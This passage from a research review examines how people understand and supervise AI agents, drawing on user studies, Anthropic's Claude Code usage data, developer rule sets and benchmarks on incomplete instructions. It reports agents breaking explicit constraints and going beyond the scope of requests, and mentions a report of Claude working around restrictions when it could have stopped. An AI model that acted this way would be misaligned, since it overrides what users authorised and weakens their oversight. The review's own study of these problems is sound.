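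Native language may explain part of the difference, since 16 people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 10 in the structural group. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in flawed suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073), though they also used a different statistical test. They did not report a similar adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where native language matters more because participants had typed about 60% of the text themselves.

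The video could also be responsible. It was more than twice as long, so viewers may have been more tired or distracted. Everyone in the other group correctly rejected a statement that the assistant did not rely on AI, but five of the 24 people who watched this video did not. The video also mentioned that the assistant filtered its suggestions. The filter removed only duplicates and blocked content, but viewers may have assumed it removed bad writing too. Rismani and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who had learned how their text shaped the suggestions may have paid more attention to content than to spelling.

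The experiment provides some evidence that better understanding can reduce vigilance, and stronger evidence that it doesn't reliably increase vigilance. Spelling was also an unlikely place to find a benefit, because people can notice that a verb doesn't agree with its subject without knowing how a language model works. Knowing that a model produces likely continuations is more useful when the assistant invents a qualification or a date, which can look perfectly correct.

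### Knowing when the AI is wrong

Explaining individual answers can fail in a similar way. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of texts and answered logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make people more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

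*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the results, which covered 1,621 people. On every question the AI got wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people working alone. The gains among people with advice came almost entirely from deferring to the AI when it was right. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they could have made if they had always known whether to rely on the AI or on their own judgement.

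More suspicion would not necessarily have helped, because people would also have rejected good advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends testing whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. A participant in the cover-letter experiment who refused every suggestion would have had a perfect score for avoiding flawed suggestions, but would have received no help.

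People may also check carefully but check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents writing code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects in some tasks than in others. Telling them to be more careful might only have led them to run more of the same tests.

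### Modelling what the AI knows

Beliefs about what an AI knows and can do have a clearer link to performance than beliefs about how it works. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, people played a word-guessing game with an AI and then answered questions about it. Those with better estimates of its abilities won more often. Knowing what a partner can do ought to help in such a game, but winning could also teach people about the AI, and good players may be more observant.

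In Riedl and Weidmann's much larger main study, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right. After adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o improved their results by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Llama alone got only 39% right, so people can't have gained just by copying its answers.

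Some people gained more than others, and they were not always those who did best alone. To find out why, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score each person's messages for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends. Here it meant adapting messages to what the AI knew or could do, for example by describing a diagram in words if the AI could not see it.

People with higher theory of mind scores did better with the AI but not reliably better alone. The estimated difference between these two effects was 0.65 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.26, so it could be very small. A narrower definition of theory of mind gave a larger and clearer difference. The same person also got slightly better responses from the AI on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual. General experience with AI can't easily explain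 this variation, because it doesn't change from one question to the next.

This evidence is still correlational, as Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge. They did not assign anyone to think harder about the AI's knowledge, and they scored people's reasoning from the same messages the AI was answering. A clear, complete message might get a good response whether or not its writer had thought about the AI. The researchers controlled for length, readability and spelling, but someone who understands a particular question well could both write a message that scores higher and get a better answer.

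The scores also measure whether people took the AI's knowledge into account, not whether they were right about it, so a user could score well by carefully explaining something the AI already knew. It is also hard to recognise which messages take the AI's knowledge into account. Individual human raters agreed poorly with one another, although their combined ratings agreed moderately well with those of the language models.

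### What users need to be right about

An accurate belief about a system is useful when it bears on a decision the user has to make. AuPair's users could use what they had learned when choosing their words, but the lesson had no clear effect on their satisfaction. The cover-letter writers had to decide whether a sentence contained a mistake, and their lesson didn't cover that. Teaching people where a system tends to fail and what the failures look like would probably be more useful. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, drivers who had repeatedly met the system's limits reacted faster when it failed without warning. A proper test would teach one group how a system works and another about its errors, but none of these experiments did that.

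Trust can also change without a change in accuracy. AuPair's untaught users became more confident without learning anything measurable, and trust in language models was higher after a short video about tools than after one about companions. Confidence is therefore a bad measure of whether training has worked.

How carefully people check for errors depends partly on how much the errors matter. A person with 20 minutes to write to a company that doesn't exist has little reason to hunt for spelling mistakes, and may sensibly spend the time on content. This is consistent with Horvitz's rule, since a missed error has almost no consequences for the writer. The same person might read a real application much more carefully, so it is risky to apply the result to someone checking an AI agent's work on their own files.

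These experiments also provide very little evidence about how users choose between the instrument view and the interpreter view. Chen and colleagues come closest, but their companion video was about whether a language model has intentions of its own, rather than whether it works out what the user intends. Their participants also read ready-made answers and gave no instructions. Khadpe and colleagues varied how competent and warm the chatbot sounded. Users might expect a trained professional to understand a vague request better than a toddler would, but the experiment did not test this.

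In a fairly simple direct comparison, researchers could ask people to have an agent clear out old files, telling half of them that it follows instructions literally and the other half that it works out what they want. The researchers could record how detailed people's instructions were, whether they checked the result, and whom they blamed for a lost file. Within each group, the agent should actually follow instructions literally for half the people and interpret them for the other half. Otherwise the experiment could not separate the effect of a belief about the agent from the effect of that belief being wrong.

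## Observation: how people divide work with AI agents

Anyone who hands a task to an AI agent has to decide how much to tell it, how closely to watch it and which choices to leave to it. Researchers have watched people make these decisions in small studies, sometimes asking them to think aloud. AI companies also have records of hundreds of thousands of working sessions. These cover far more people but contain only what users typed and did, not what they believed.

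### Thirty-one people try an agent for the first time

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) first reviewed 102 products marketed as AI agents, excluding those for specialists. They found three main uses: operating other software for the user, creating documents such as slides or websites, and finding and analysing information. On their page for the published version, *Why Johnny can't use agents* (2026), they count 31, 33 and 87 products in these groups, with some products in more than one. Most products therefore offered help with information, where a wrong guess usually does less harm than it does when booking a flight.

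The researchers then watched 31 people in the United States use two agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person attempted two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Twenty participants used generative AI daily or almost daily, but none had used an agent before.

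Most people managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be doable, and they liked the agents. Average usability ratings ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. But the researchers also identified five barriers:

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Agents did not behave as users expected | Some people gave only the first step of a task, and the agent treated it as the whole task |
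| Agents presumed trust they had not earned | An agent planned a trip without asking whether the user wanted one bed or two |
| Agents did not adapt to how people liked to work | Some people wanted a say in every slide, but the agents tended to go ahead alone |
| Communication took too much effort | Manus produced its log of actions faster than people could read it |
| Agents did not recognise their own limits | Operator got stuck on slide-making websites that it could not control |

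Operator needed an outside program to make slides, so it repeatedly asked users to take over its browser with a "Take Over" button, sign in to Google Slides and hand back control. Users who expected it to make the slides itself thought it was telling them to do the work. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one participant complained. A clearer button label might have made it clear that Operator needed only a login.

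Many participants hesitated before sending a request because they didn't know how long the agent would take or how much it would produce. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". People's expectations could evidently change within an hour. One participant said that the first prompt had to be perfect, which fits the instrument view, but the same person had expected to supply the source material for some slides and was pleasantly surprised when the agent did the research. Another participant came to see the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant".

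One participant blamed both the agent and themselves. They asked for slides about bats, got a series of photographs with very little text, and complained that the agent "thinks I'm an expert at bats", but they also thought a more specific request would have worked the first time. When Operator froze, they suggested that their own ignorance of the program might be the cause. Fourteen of the 31 people encountered at least one technical error, and some kept rewording their prompts as if the agent had misunderstood them. Websites that blocked automated visitors may have caused some of these errors.

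Shome and colleagues write that some users saw agents as "thought partners" and others as "execution tools", but they don't say how many. A thought partner also doesn't necessarily have to interpret what the user wants. In their main example of a thought partner, a person does the basic work alone and uses AI to check it, which requires little guessing about what the person wants.

These are good observations of beginners, but some of the problems may disappear with practice or with newer products. OpenAI has already merged Operator into another agent. Novelty may also have raised the participants' ratings.

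### A researcher secretly plays the agent

Another way to study users is to have a person imitate the agent, so that researchers can decide when it makes mistakes. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind, done at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University with 20 employees of a large technology company. Participants typed requests into a chat window and watched what they thought was an AI carry them out on a holiday rental or shopping site, while a researcher in another room moved the mouse. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, according to *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), and the researchers revealed the deception at the end.

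The tasks included planned difficulties. Participants asked for a trip to Springfield, a name that several towns share. The "agent" chose the wrong dates for one booking, and got stuck in a loop while looking for waterfront homes under $500 a night. It also reached points where it was about to make a payment or contact customer service. Participants' comments show what they wanted to control at each stage:

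| Stage | What participants wanted |
|---|---|
| Before starting | Limits on which apps and data the agent could use, and often a plan that marked the risky steps |
| During routine steps | Visible actions and a way to interrupt, without having to watch everything |
| When a request was ambiguous | A sensible guess if little depended on it, and otherwise a question |
| Before an irreversible step | A request for permission |
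| After a mistake | A way to go back one step without starting again |

Participants agreed most about irreversible steps. One was happy for the agent to log in and add a payment method, but wanted it to stop just before the final click. Another thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger purchases. Both views fit Horvitz's rule that the threshold for acting rises with the harm a wrong action would do.

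Participants disagreed more about how an agent should handle ambiguity. One said that a personal assistant would know which city they meant. Another objected that if the agent silently picked one of two similar products, they might never learn that the other existed. Someone comparing products may not have decided what they want, in which case the agent can't infer it.

Most participants preferred to state a goal and leave the clicks to the agent. They would give exact steps for a procedure they wanted to repeat, or to show someone how to use a website. One participant would start with the goal and give more detailed instructions only if that failed.

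Familiarity with the task also mattered. A participant who had never registered a bus card wanted the agent to go through the registration step by step, even though little was at stake. This is reasonable, because someone who has never done a task is less likely to notice a mistake.

Participants liked being able to see the agent's actions, but doubted that they would watch closely in everyday use. An interrupt button is little help to someone who isn't watching, which is a good reason to require approval before a purchase. However, participants formed these opinions in a single session, and Cheng, Liang and colleagues did not report how many people held each one. People who want to approve every purchase now may get tired of doing so over time. Usage records can show whether habits like this change.

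### How Anthropic attributed decisions

The largest published records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and related work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A classifier based on a language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished. Execution decisions were about matters such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

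Suppose a user asks Claude to speed up a slow search page by storing recent results, and to stop once the page loads in under a second. The user has chosen the approach and the finishing point, while Claude chooses which files to change and writes the code. If the user had asked only for a faster search page, Claude would have had to make the planning decisions too.

These percentages are inexact because they count trivial and important decisions equally and depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. Changing ten files could count as one decision or ten. Claude also often stops to offer a choice of approaches. If the user picks one, the classifier may count that as the user's planning decision, even though Claude supplied the options.

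Another weakness is that Anthropic relied on its own model to judge who had decided what. The company says its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions and broadly matched automatic records, such as whether any code had changed, but those records don't show who chose an approach. When staff checked Claude's judgements for an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), they found that it sometimes reported human involvement in an agent's actions where there was none. If the newer classifier makes the same mistake, users' true share of planning is below 70%.

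The analysis also excludes sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. Users presumably make fewer decisions in those sessions, so the 70% figure applies only to people who chose to stay involved.

### Why experts' prompts lead to more work

Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. Claude took about 5 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, for each prompt from a novice and about 12 for each prompt from an expert.

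Part of this gap reflects the kinds of work people brought. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found about 9% more actions for each step up its five-point scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more before the adjustment.

Experts may have gotten longer runs because their instructions left Claude less to guess, so the longer runs don't show that experts relied more on Claude to work out what they wanted. Users who handed over the planning also got long runs. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions. The number of actions therefore measures how much users delegated, but not whether they expected an instrument or an interpreter.

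More expert users also succeeded more often. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. However, the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts. A session in which Claude keeps correcting the user's mistakes may look both inexpert and unsuccessful, which would exaggerate the link.

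### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can have it approve all actions automatically. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

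Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And not every interruption is a correction. Users supplied missing technical information or corrected Claude in 32% of interruptions, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

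The most experienced users were also an unusual group. The comparison, which Anthropic published on February 18, 2026, covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way had probably left or used the product less.

Selection alone could produce a similar rise in automatic approval. Suppose that 80% of new users approve everything automatically in 15% of their sessions, and the other 20% do so in 45%. The average among new users is 21%. If only the second group continues to 750 sessions, the average rises to 45% even though nobody has changed their habits. Following the same people over time would show how much of the real increase came from experience.

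Anthropic sells the agent, so it also has an interest in how people interpret these results. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be right, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments or catch important mistakes. The interruption rates are more trustworthy than the split between planning and execution, because software can record an interruption without interpreting it.

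### Evidence from outside Anthropic

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and did not compensate with more safeguards. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards might not reveal that the agent had read a password or deleted data.

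The survey supports one part of Anthropic's account. Developers were least likely to give agents a lot of autonomy in planning (34%) and most likely to do so in testing (53%). But differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2%. An average split between planning and execution therefore hides large differences among users. The developers chose to respond and reported their own behavior, and they may remember supervising agents more carefully than they did.

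Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined logs of 20,574 real sessions with several coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or complained, and two experts judged that 93% of a sample were genuine. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gone beyond the scope of the request in 10%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

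In one example of a broken constraint, a developer asked for a small database change and the agent expanded it into a much larger procedure. In an example of misread intent, a developer asked an agent to divide results into pages, wanting separate pages, but the agent made the results load continuously as the user scrolled. About 44% of the misreadings followed a request that left out something important.

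Users seem to correct agents much more often after a turn than during it. Tang and colleagues cite Baumann and colleagues' earlier study of about 6,000 sessions, in which users interrupted the agent 5% of the time but objected to its output in 41% of turns. Correcting code afterwards is often good enough, because developers can test it and restore an earlier version. Later correction is less useful when an agent has already sent an email or paid for a hotel.

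About 90% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' logs made developers do extra work or trust the agent less, but did no irreversible damage. The logs include only visible objections, so the count leaves out cases where a developer quietly fixed the code or never noticed the mistake. The percentages are also shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents disobeyed or misunderstood.

### Instrument, interpreter or both?

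In the split Anthropic describes, people decide what to build and leave the details to Claude. This is compatible with either view, although at first it seems to show people using Claude as an instrument. Handing over the details is only delegation, and people also delegate to a thermostat. What users leave unsaid about the result itself is better evidence that they see Claude as an agent that interprets what they want.

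Developers often leave such gaps and object when the agent fills them badly. They object even more often when it ignores a stated limit. The most likely explanation is that they treat agents as part instrument and part interpreter, expecting them to interpret vague instructions and obey explicit ones. A good human colleague would do both, because an explicit limit is usually strong evidence of what someone wants. The long briefs for AI in the Compass study similarly combine strict conditions with room for judgement.

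The Apple study suggests that this mixture extends beyond programming. Participants generally wanted to state goals and let the agent navigate a website, but wanted a veto over purchases and other irreversible steps. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), some users of a coding agent trusted it with the intermediate steps and cared mainly about the outcome, while others inspected the steps to feel more in control. People can therefore agree that an agent should interpret their requests but disagree about how closely to supervise it.

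The evidence for a mixture is much stronger for coding than for other work. Outside coding, it rests mainly on 51 people in short research sessions, 20 of whom were actually instructing a human. Lawyers or doctors might keep more execution decisions for themselves because they can't run a quick test to check an agent's work. Or they might delegate more if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

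Even in coding, people's behaviour doesn't reliably show what they believe about an agent. When a developer objects that an agent misread a request, the objection shows what the developer wanted, but not that they had expected the agent to understand. A user who turns on automatic approval may trust Claude to interpret their requests, or may just be tired of approving each action.

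## What developers ask of their models, and how models handle unclear instructions

How an AI agent fills a gap in its instructions depends largely on how its developer trained it. Several developers now publish rules on how far their models may go in guessing what someone wants. Researchers test how agents handle these gaps by removing details from tasks and recording what the agents do. In one demanding test from October 2026, eight leading models completed an average of about 74% of tasks when given full instructions, but about 15% when they had to discover most of the requirements themselves.

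### How ratings taught models to follow instructions

Early language models only continued text. Asked to explain gravity to a six-year-old, OpenAI's GPT-3 might produce a list of similar requests, because such a list is a likely continuation. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. If this second model gives two answers the scores a and b, its predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first is

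1/(1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write answers that would score highly. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's even when the new model was less than a hundredth the size.

This training already rewarded some guessing about what users meant. The raters' guidelines counted it as helpful to answer the question someone had meant to ask, even if they had asked it wrongly. But the raters had not written most of the requests, so they were guessing too, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater's reading could differ from the user's. A model trained this way learns what a stranger would think the user meant. The guidelines allowed clarifying questions for very confusing requests, but ratings may still discourage them, because a rater may well prefer a finished essay to a question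 about how long it should be.

### Anthropic: judgement within the scope of the task

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and is central to their training. In the January version, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to unstated goals and standards. Claude should also stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. It can point out that a plan looks mistaken, but it should leave the decision to the person it is working for.

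Askell and colleagues recognise that an agent on a long task can waste a lot of time waiting for an answer, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by sending a question and making easily reversible choices in the meantime. It should be much more willing to pause just before a destructive action. If it can't complete a task as specified, it can say so. Anthropic prefers this to Claude bypassing a safeguard.

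Anthropic deliberately chose these broad principles, though two people could apply them differently. Fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, as Anthropic acknowledges, but a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. The company keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. For ordinary requests, it accepts some of the unpredictability Shneiderman warned about so that the model can handle unusual cases better.

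### OpenAI: fill in the details and control the side effects

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example very similar to the one about old files, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes everything on it. To avoid such mistakes, the model should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate.

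In conversation, OpenAI wants the model to usually attempt an answer and state its assumptions. The model should ask first if a wrong assumption would do too much harm or if the request is too unclear. This rule is roughly Horvitz's threshold put into words. For long tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree beforehand on which smaller goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must check back.

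OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". It also ranks instructions by source. When two conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the one with more authority, so OpenAI still treats the wording as relevant when the purpose is known.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the strategy of an earlier version of the spec as "do what I mean", which is also what Teitelman's DWIM stands for. He agrees that models have to follow the spirit of their instructions to work well, and that language models are good at this, but he doubts it will be enough once they are much more capable. He also objects that OpenAI implicitly assumes it is dealing only with tools.

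### Microsoft: limits on what an agent may do

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models and opened a six-week consultation. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The code has the most authority, followed by the policies of operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on the models) and then users' preferences, according to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026).

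An agent working by itself has an agreed stopping condition, and may not continue past it or restart until someone authorises the agent again. It should have no more access than it needs, and should show people any lasting change before making it. Text it finds in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems has no authority over it by default. If the only way to complete a task would seriously violate the code, the model must fail the task.

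The provisions Hennis describes limit what an agent does but don't specify how it should interpret a vague request, so an agent could follow all of them and still misunderstand its user. Their advantage is that anyone with a record of the agent's actions can check whether it stopped when it should have, whereas deciding whether it chose the most plausible interpretation also takes judgement.

When Microsoft published the draft, it was not training its models on it. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore doesn't explain how Microsoft's models behave now.

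### "Clean up my desktop" under the three sets of rules

Suppose the desktop holds 60 items, including screenshots, old installers and two versions of a contract. A desktop with nothing on it is certainly clean, so deleting everything would satisfy the words. Applied to this request, the rules come out roughly as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How literally to take it | Choose the most plausible meaning, probably a tidier desktop with the documents kept | Follow the purpose as well as the words | Apply the limits on action whichever meaning the agent chooses |
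| When to stop and ask | Before deleting anything, while getting on with reversible work | When a wrong assumption would do real harm | Before any lasting change, and before going past the agreed stopping point |
| What to do beyond the request | Mention that the two contracts differ, and leave them alone | Only what the agreed scope allows | Nothing that needs more access or a new authorisation |

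None of the three companies would let the agent empty the desktop without checking with the user. They differ more over harmless steps, such as moving the screenshots into a new folder. Under Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules, the agent would probably move them and then report what it had done. Under Microsoft's, it would show the user the plan first if moving files counts as a lasting change. People could reasonably prefer either approach, since moving the files right away saves time, but seeing the plan first helps users who remember where they left everything.

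All three developers also make the model answer to more than one party, which neither the instrument view nor the interpreter view accounts for. Suppose the user's employer has told the agent to keep contracts on the desktop because the nightly backup copies only that folder. The agent must consider the employer's purpose as well as the user's. If the user has never heard of the rule, an agent that follows it by tidying everything except the contracts will seem to have misunderstood the request.

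Published rules are good evidence of what a developer wants but weaker evidence of what its models do. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude may not always live up to it. The company's October 2026 report described Claude working around restrictions when it could have stopped, which is nearly the opposite of what Askell and colleagues had asked for nine months earlier.

### When a newer model is more literal

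In April 2025, OpenAI told developers in its prompting guide that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred more of what users wanted. Anthropic gave similar advice that spring in its guide to its Claude 4 models. People who had liked earlier models doing more than they asked might now have to request the extra work.

Anthropic's later guidance for Claude 4.5 gave developers a choice of two sample instructions. One told Claude to make changes by default and infer the most useful action when the request was unclear. The other told it to leave files alone unless the user had clearly asked for a change. Interlisp users had much the same choice in the 1970s between DWIM's TRUSTING and CAUTIOUS modes.

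Newer models have replaced all of these, so the advice no longer describes the models people use. It still shows that developers can make a model more or less literal, and that they don't always move in the same direction. Someone who learned to write short, loose requests for one model may get worse results from its successor, even if the successor is more capable.

### Tests in which the user knows what is missing

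*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents notice that an instruction is incomplete. It used underspecified versions of real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and measured whether models detected the gap, asked useful questions, and did better work with the answers. The simulated user had all the missing information, so an agent could get it by asking.

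Models had trouble distinguishing complete instructions from incomplete ones. When instructions were incomplete, interacting with the user improved their performance by up to 74% relative to working alone. With the maximum increase, an agent that had solved 20 problems out of 100 would solve about 35.

The study dates from February 2025, so its finding about detection may no longer hold for current models. Its division of the problem into three skills is more likely to remain useful, because an agent can ask good questions and still fail to notice when it needs to ask one.

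In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them gradually, in more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Average performance on six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the model received everything at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the drop, so the way the researchers had divided the instructions was not the main cause. Models tended to attempt a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on that answer after the user had supplied the missing details.

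The 39% figure is also out of date, since the newest of those models are from early 2025. But the pattern is a plausible risk for any system that starts work before it has the facts, and people do it too.

More recent papers focus on the questions agents ask. *ClarEval* (2026) makes coding tasks unclear by removing the goal, leaving out a necessary condition, or replacing exact terms with vague ones. But it instructs the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous or lacks important details, so it tests how well an agent asks when told to more than whether it would ask unprompted. *Asking What Matters* (2026) aims to improve the questions coding agents ask, partly so that users can answer them with less effort.

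### A test in which the user doesn't know either

A clarifying question works only if the user knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user doesn't. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". This seems sensible to the owner, but the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that adds the retry will charge those customers twice. Asking the owner whether to retry failed payments won't prevent this, because the owner will say yes.

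Gaps of this kind seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real working sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later from the project. The other 48% presumably had to come from the user, so even an agent that read carefully would have needed to ask questions or be corrected.

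Liu and colleagues then built a test called TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements, all of which an agent can discover from the project's files and records or by running experiments. The partial instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50%, and two in 11%. When an agent submits work that fails, a simulated user sees a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent can submit up to four times.

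The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent received the partial instruction and orders to treat it as the complete specification. In the second, it received the same instruction but was to treat it as evidence, investigate the project, and ask questions if necessary. In the third, the instruction contained all five requirements. They tested 12 models, none of them Claude. Four smaller models did badly even with full instructions, so their results reveal little about inferring requirements. The other eight completed these shares of the tasks:

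| Model | Partial, taken literally | Partial, taken as evidence | The same, after four submissions | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3% | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9% | 11% | 31% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 19% | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 11% | 28% | 63% | 81% |
| Average of all eight | 7% | 15% | 43% | 74% |

Individual models' task completion rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they went from full to partial instructions. The scoring magnifies this loss, because a task counts as complete only if the agent meets all five requirements. On average, the eight models met 92% of the individual requirements with full instructions and 57% with partial ones. If an agent had an independent 57% chance of meeting each requirement, it would complete only about 6% of tasks, compared with about 66% for an agent with a 92% chance. An agent that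 gets most things right without being told can therefore score very low, although the strict measure is the right one in the case of the double charges.

Agents told to be literal met 36% of the requirements, although the instructions covered only about 14% on average. The agents may have met some of the other requirements through ordinary good programming, or they may not have been completely literal. Either way, the comparison probably understates what a truly literal agent would miss.

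### Why the agents missed what was in front of them

The models usually had the skill to do the work. After a failed submission, they fixed 45% of the problems the user reported by the next attempt and another 15% by the attempt after that. They left the other 40% unfixed after both attempts, but the same models met 84% of the requirements behind those problems when the full instructions spelled them out.

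Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to the form of the complaint. A user reports that a particular order went wrong, whereas a specification contains the rule for all orders. Agents often repaired the reported order but left the rule broken. They were also poor at looking for further problems on their own. After the first submission, each of the eight models met at most 18% of its remaining requirements before anyone mentioned them.

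There were exceptions. On one task, Kimi-K3 met three of the five requirements at the first attempt, including two it had worked out from the records. GPT-5.6-Luna met only one at first, but fixed each of the next three as soon as the user complained, and also met the last one, which nobody had mentioned. Someone judging only by the finished work might think the two models equally good, even though customers had to deal with Luna's early versions, which missed more of the requirements.

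Agents working from partial instructions did worse when they had to find the missing requirements by reading. The eight models achieved 56% to 81% of the score they got with full instructions on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. When an agent misses a software requirement, the mistake tends to show up when it runs the program. Missing a research requirement, such as which measurements to exclude, doesn't cause an error message, so the agent has to find the requirement in the records. Much office work is probably similar, since leaving the wrong clause in a contract doesn't cause an error message either.

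When three models wrote a plan before starting work, none completed more tasks than without one, and two met noticeably fewer requirements. Liu and colleagues found that agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the job. This counts against the common advice to ask an agent for a plan first, at least when nobody who knows the requirements checks the plan. The test did not include a user who might read the plan and notice what was missing.

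The results are fairly reliable for the tasks tested. When the whole evaluation was repeated three times for two of the models, their average scores varied far less than they did between arrangements. But the tasks don't represent everyday requests. An AI system drafted them, with most of the requirements deliberately removed, and people then reviewed and repaired them. In the real sessions, 44% began with a sufficient instruction. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Testing experienced engineers on the same partial instructions would help, because most people might also miss some of what the agents missed.

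### Too literal or too free

An agent can follow the wording and defeat its purpose, or it can act on a wrong idea of what the user wants. The same requests can produce either mistake:

| | Following the letter against the purpose | Acting on a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up my desktop" | Leaves the desktop empty | Files a contract where its owner will never look |
| "Add a retry module to pay again" | Charges some customers twice | Stops retrying payments, including those that failed |
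| 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined | 21 | 25 |

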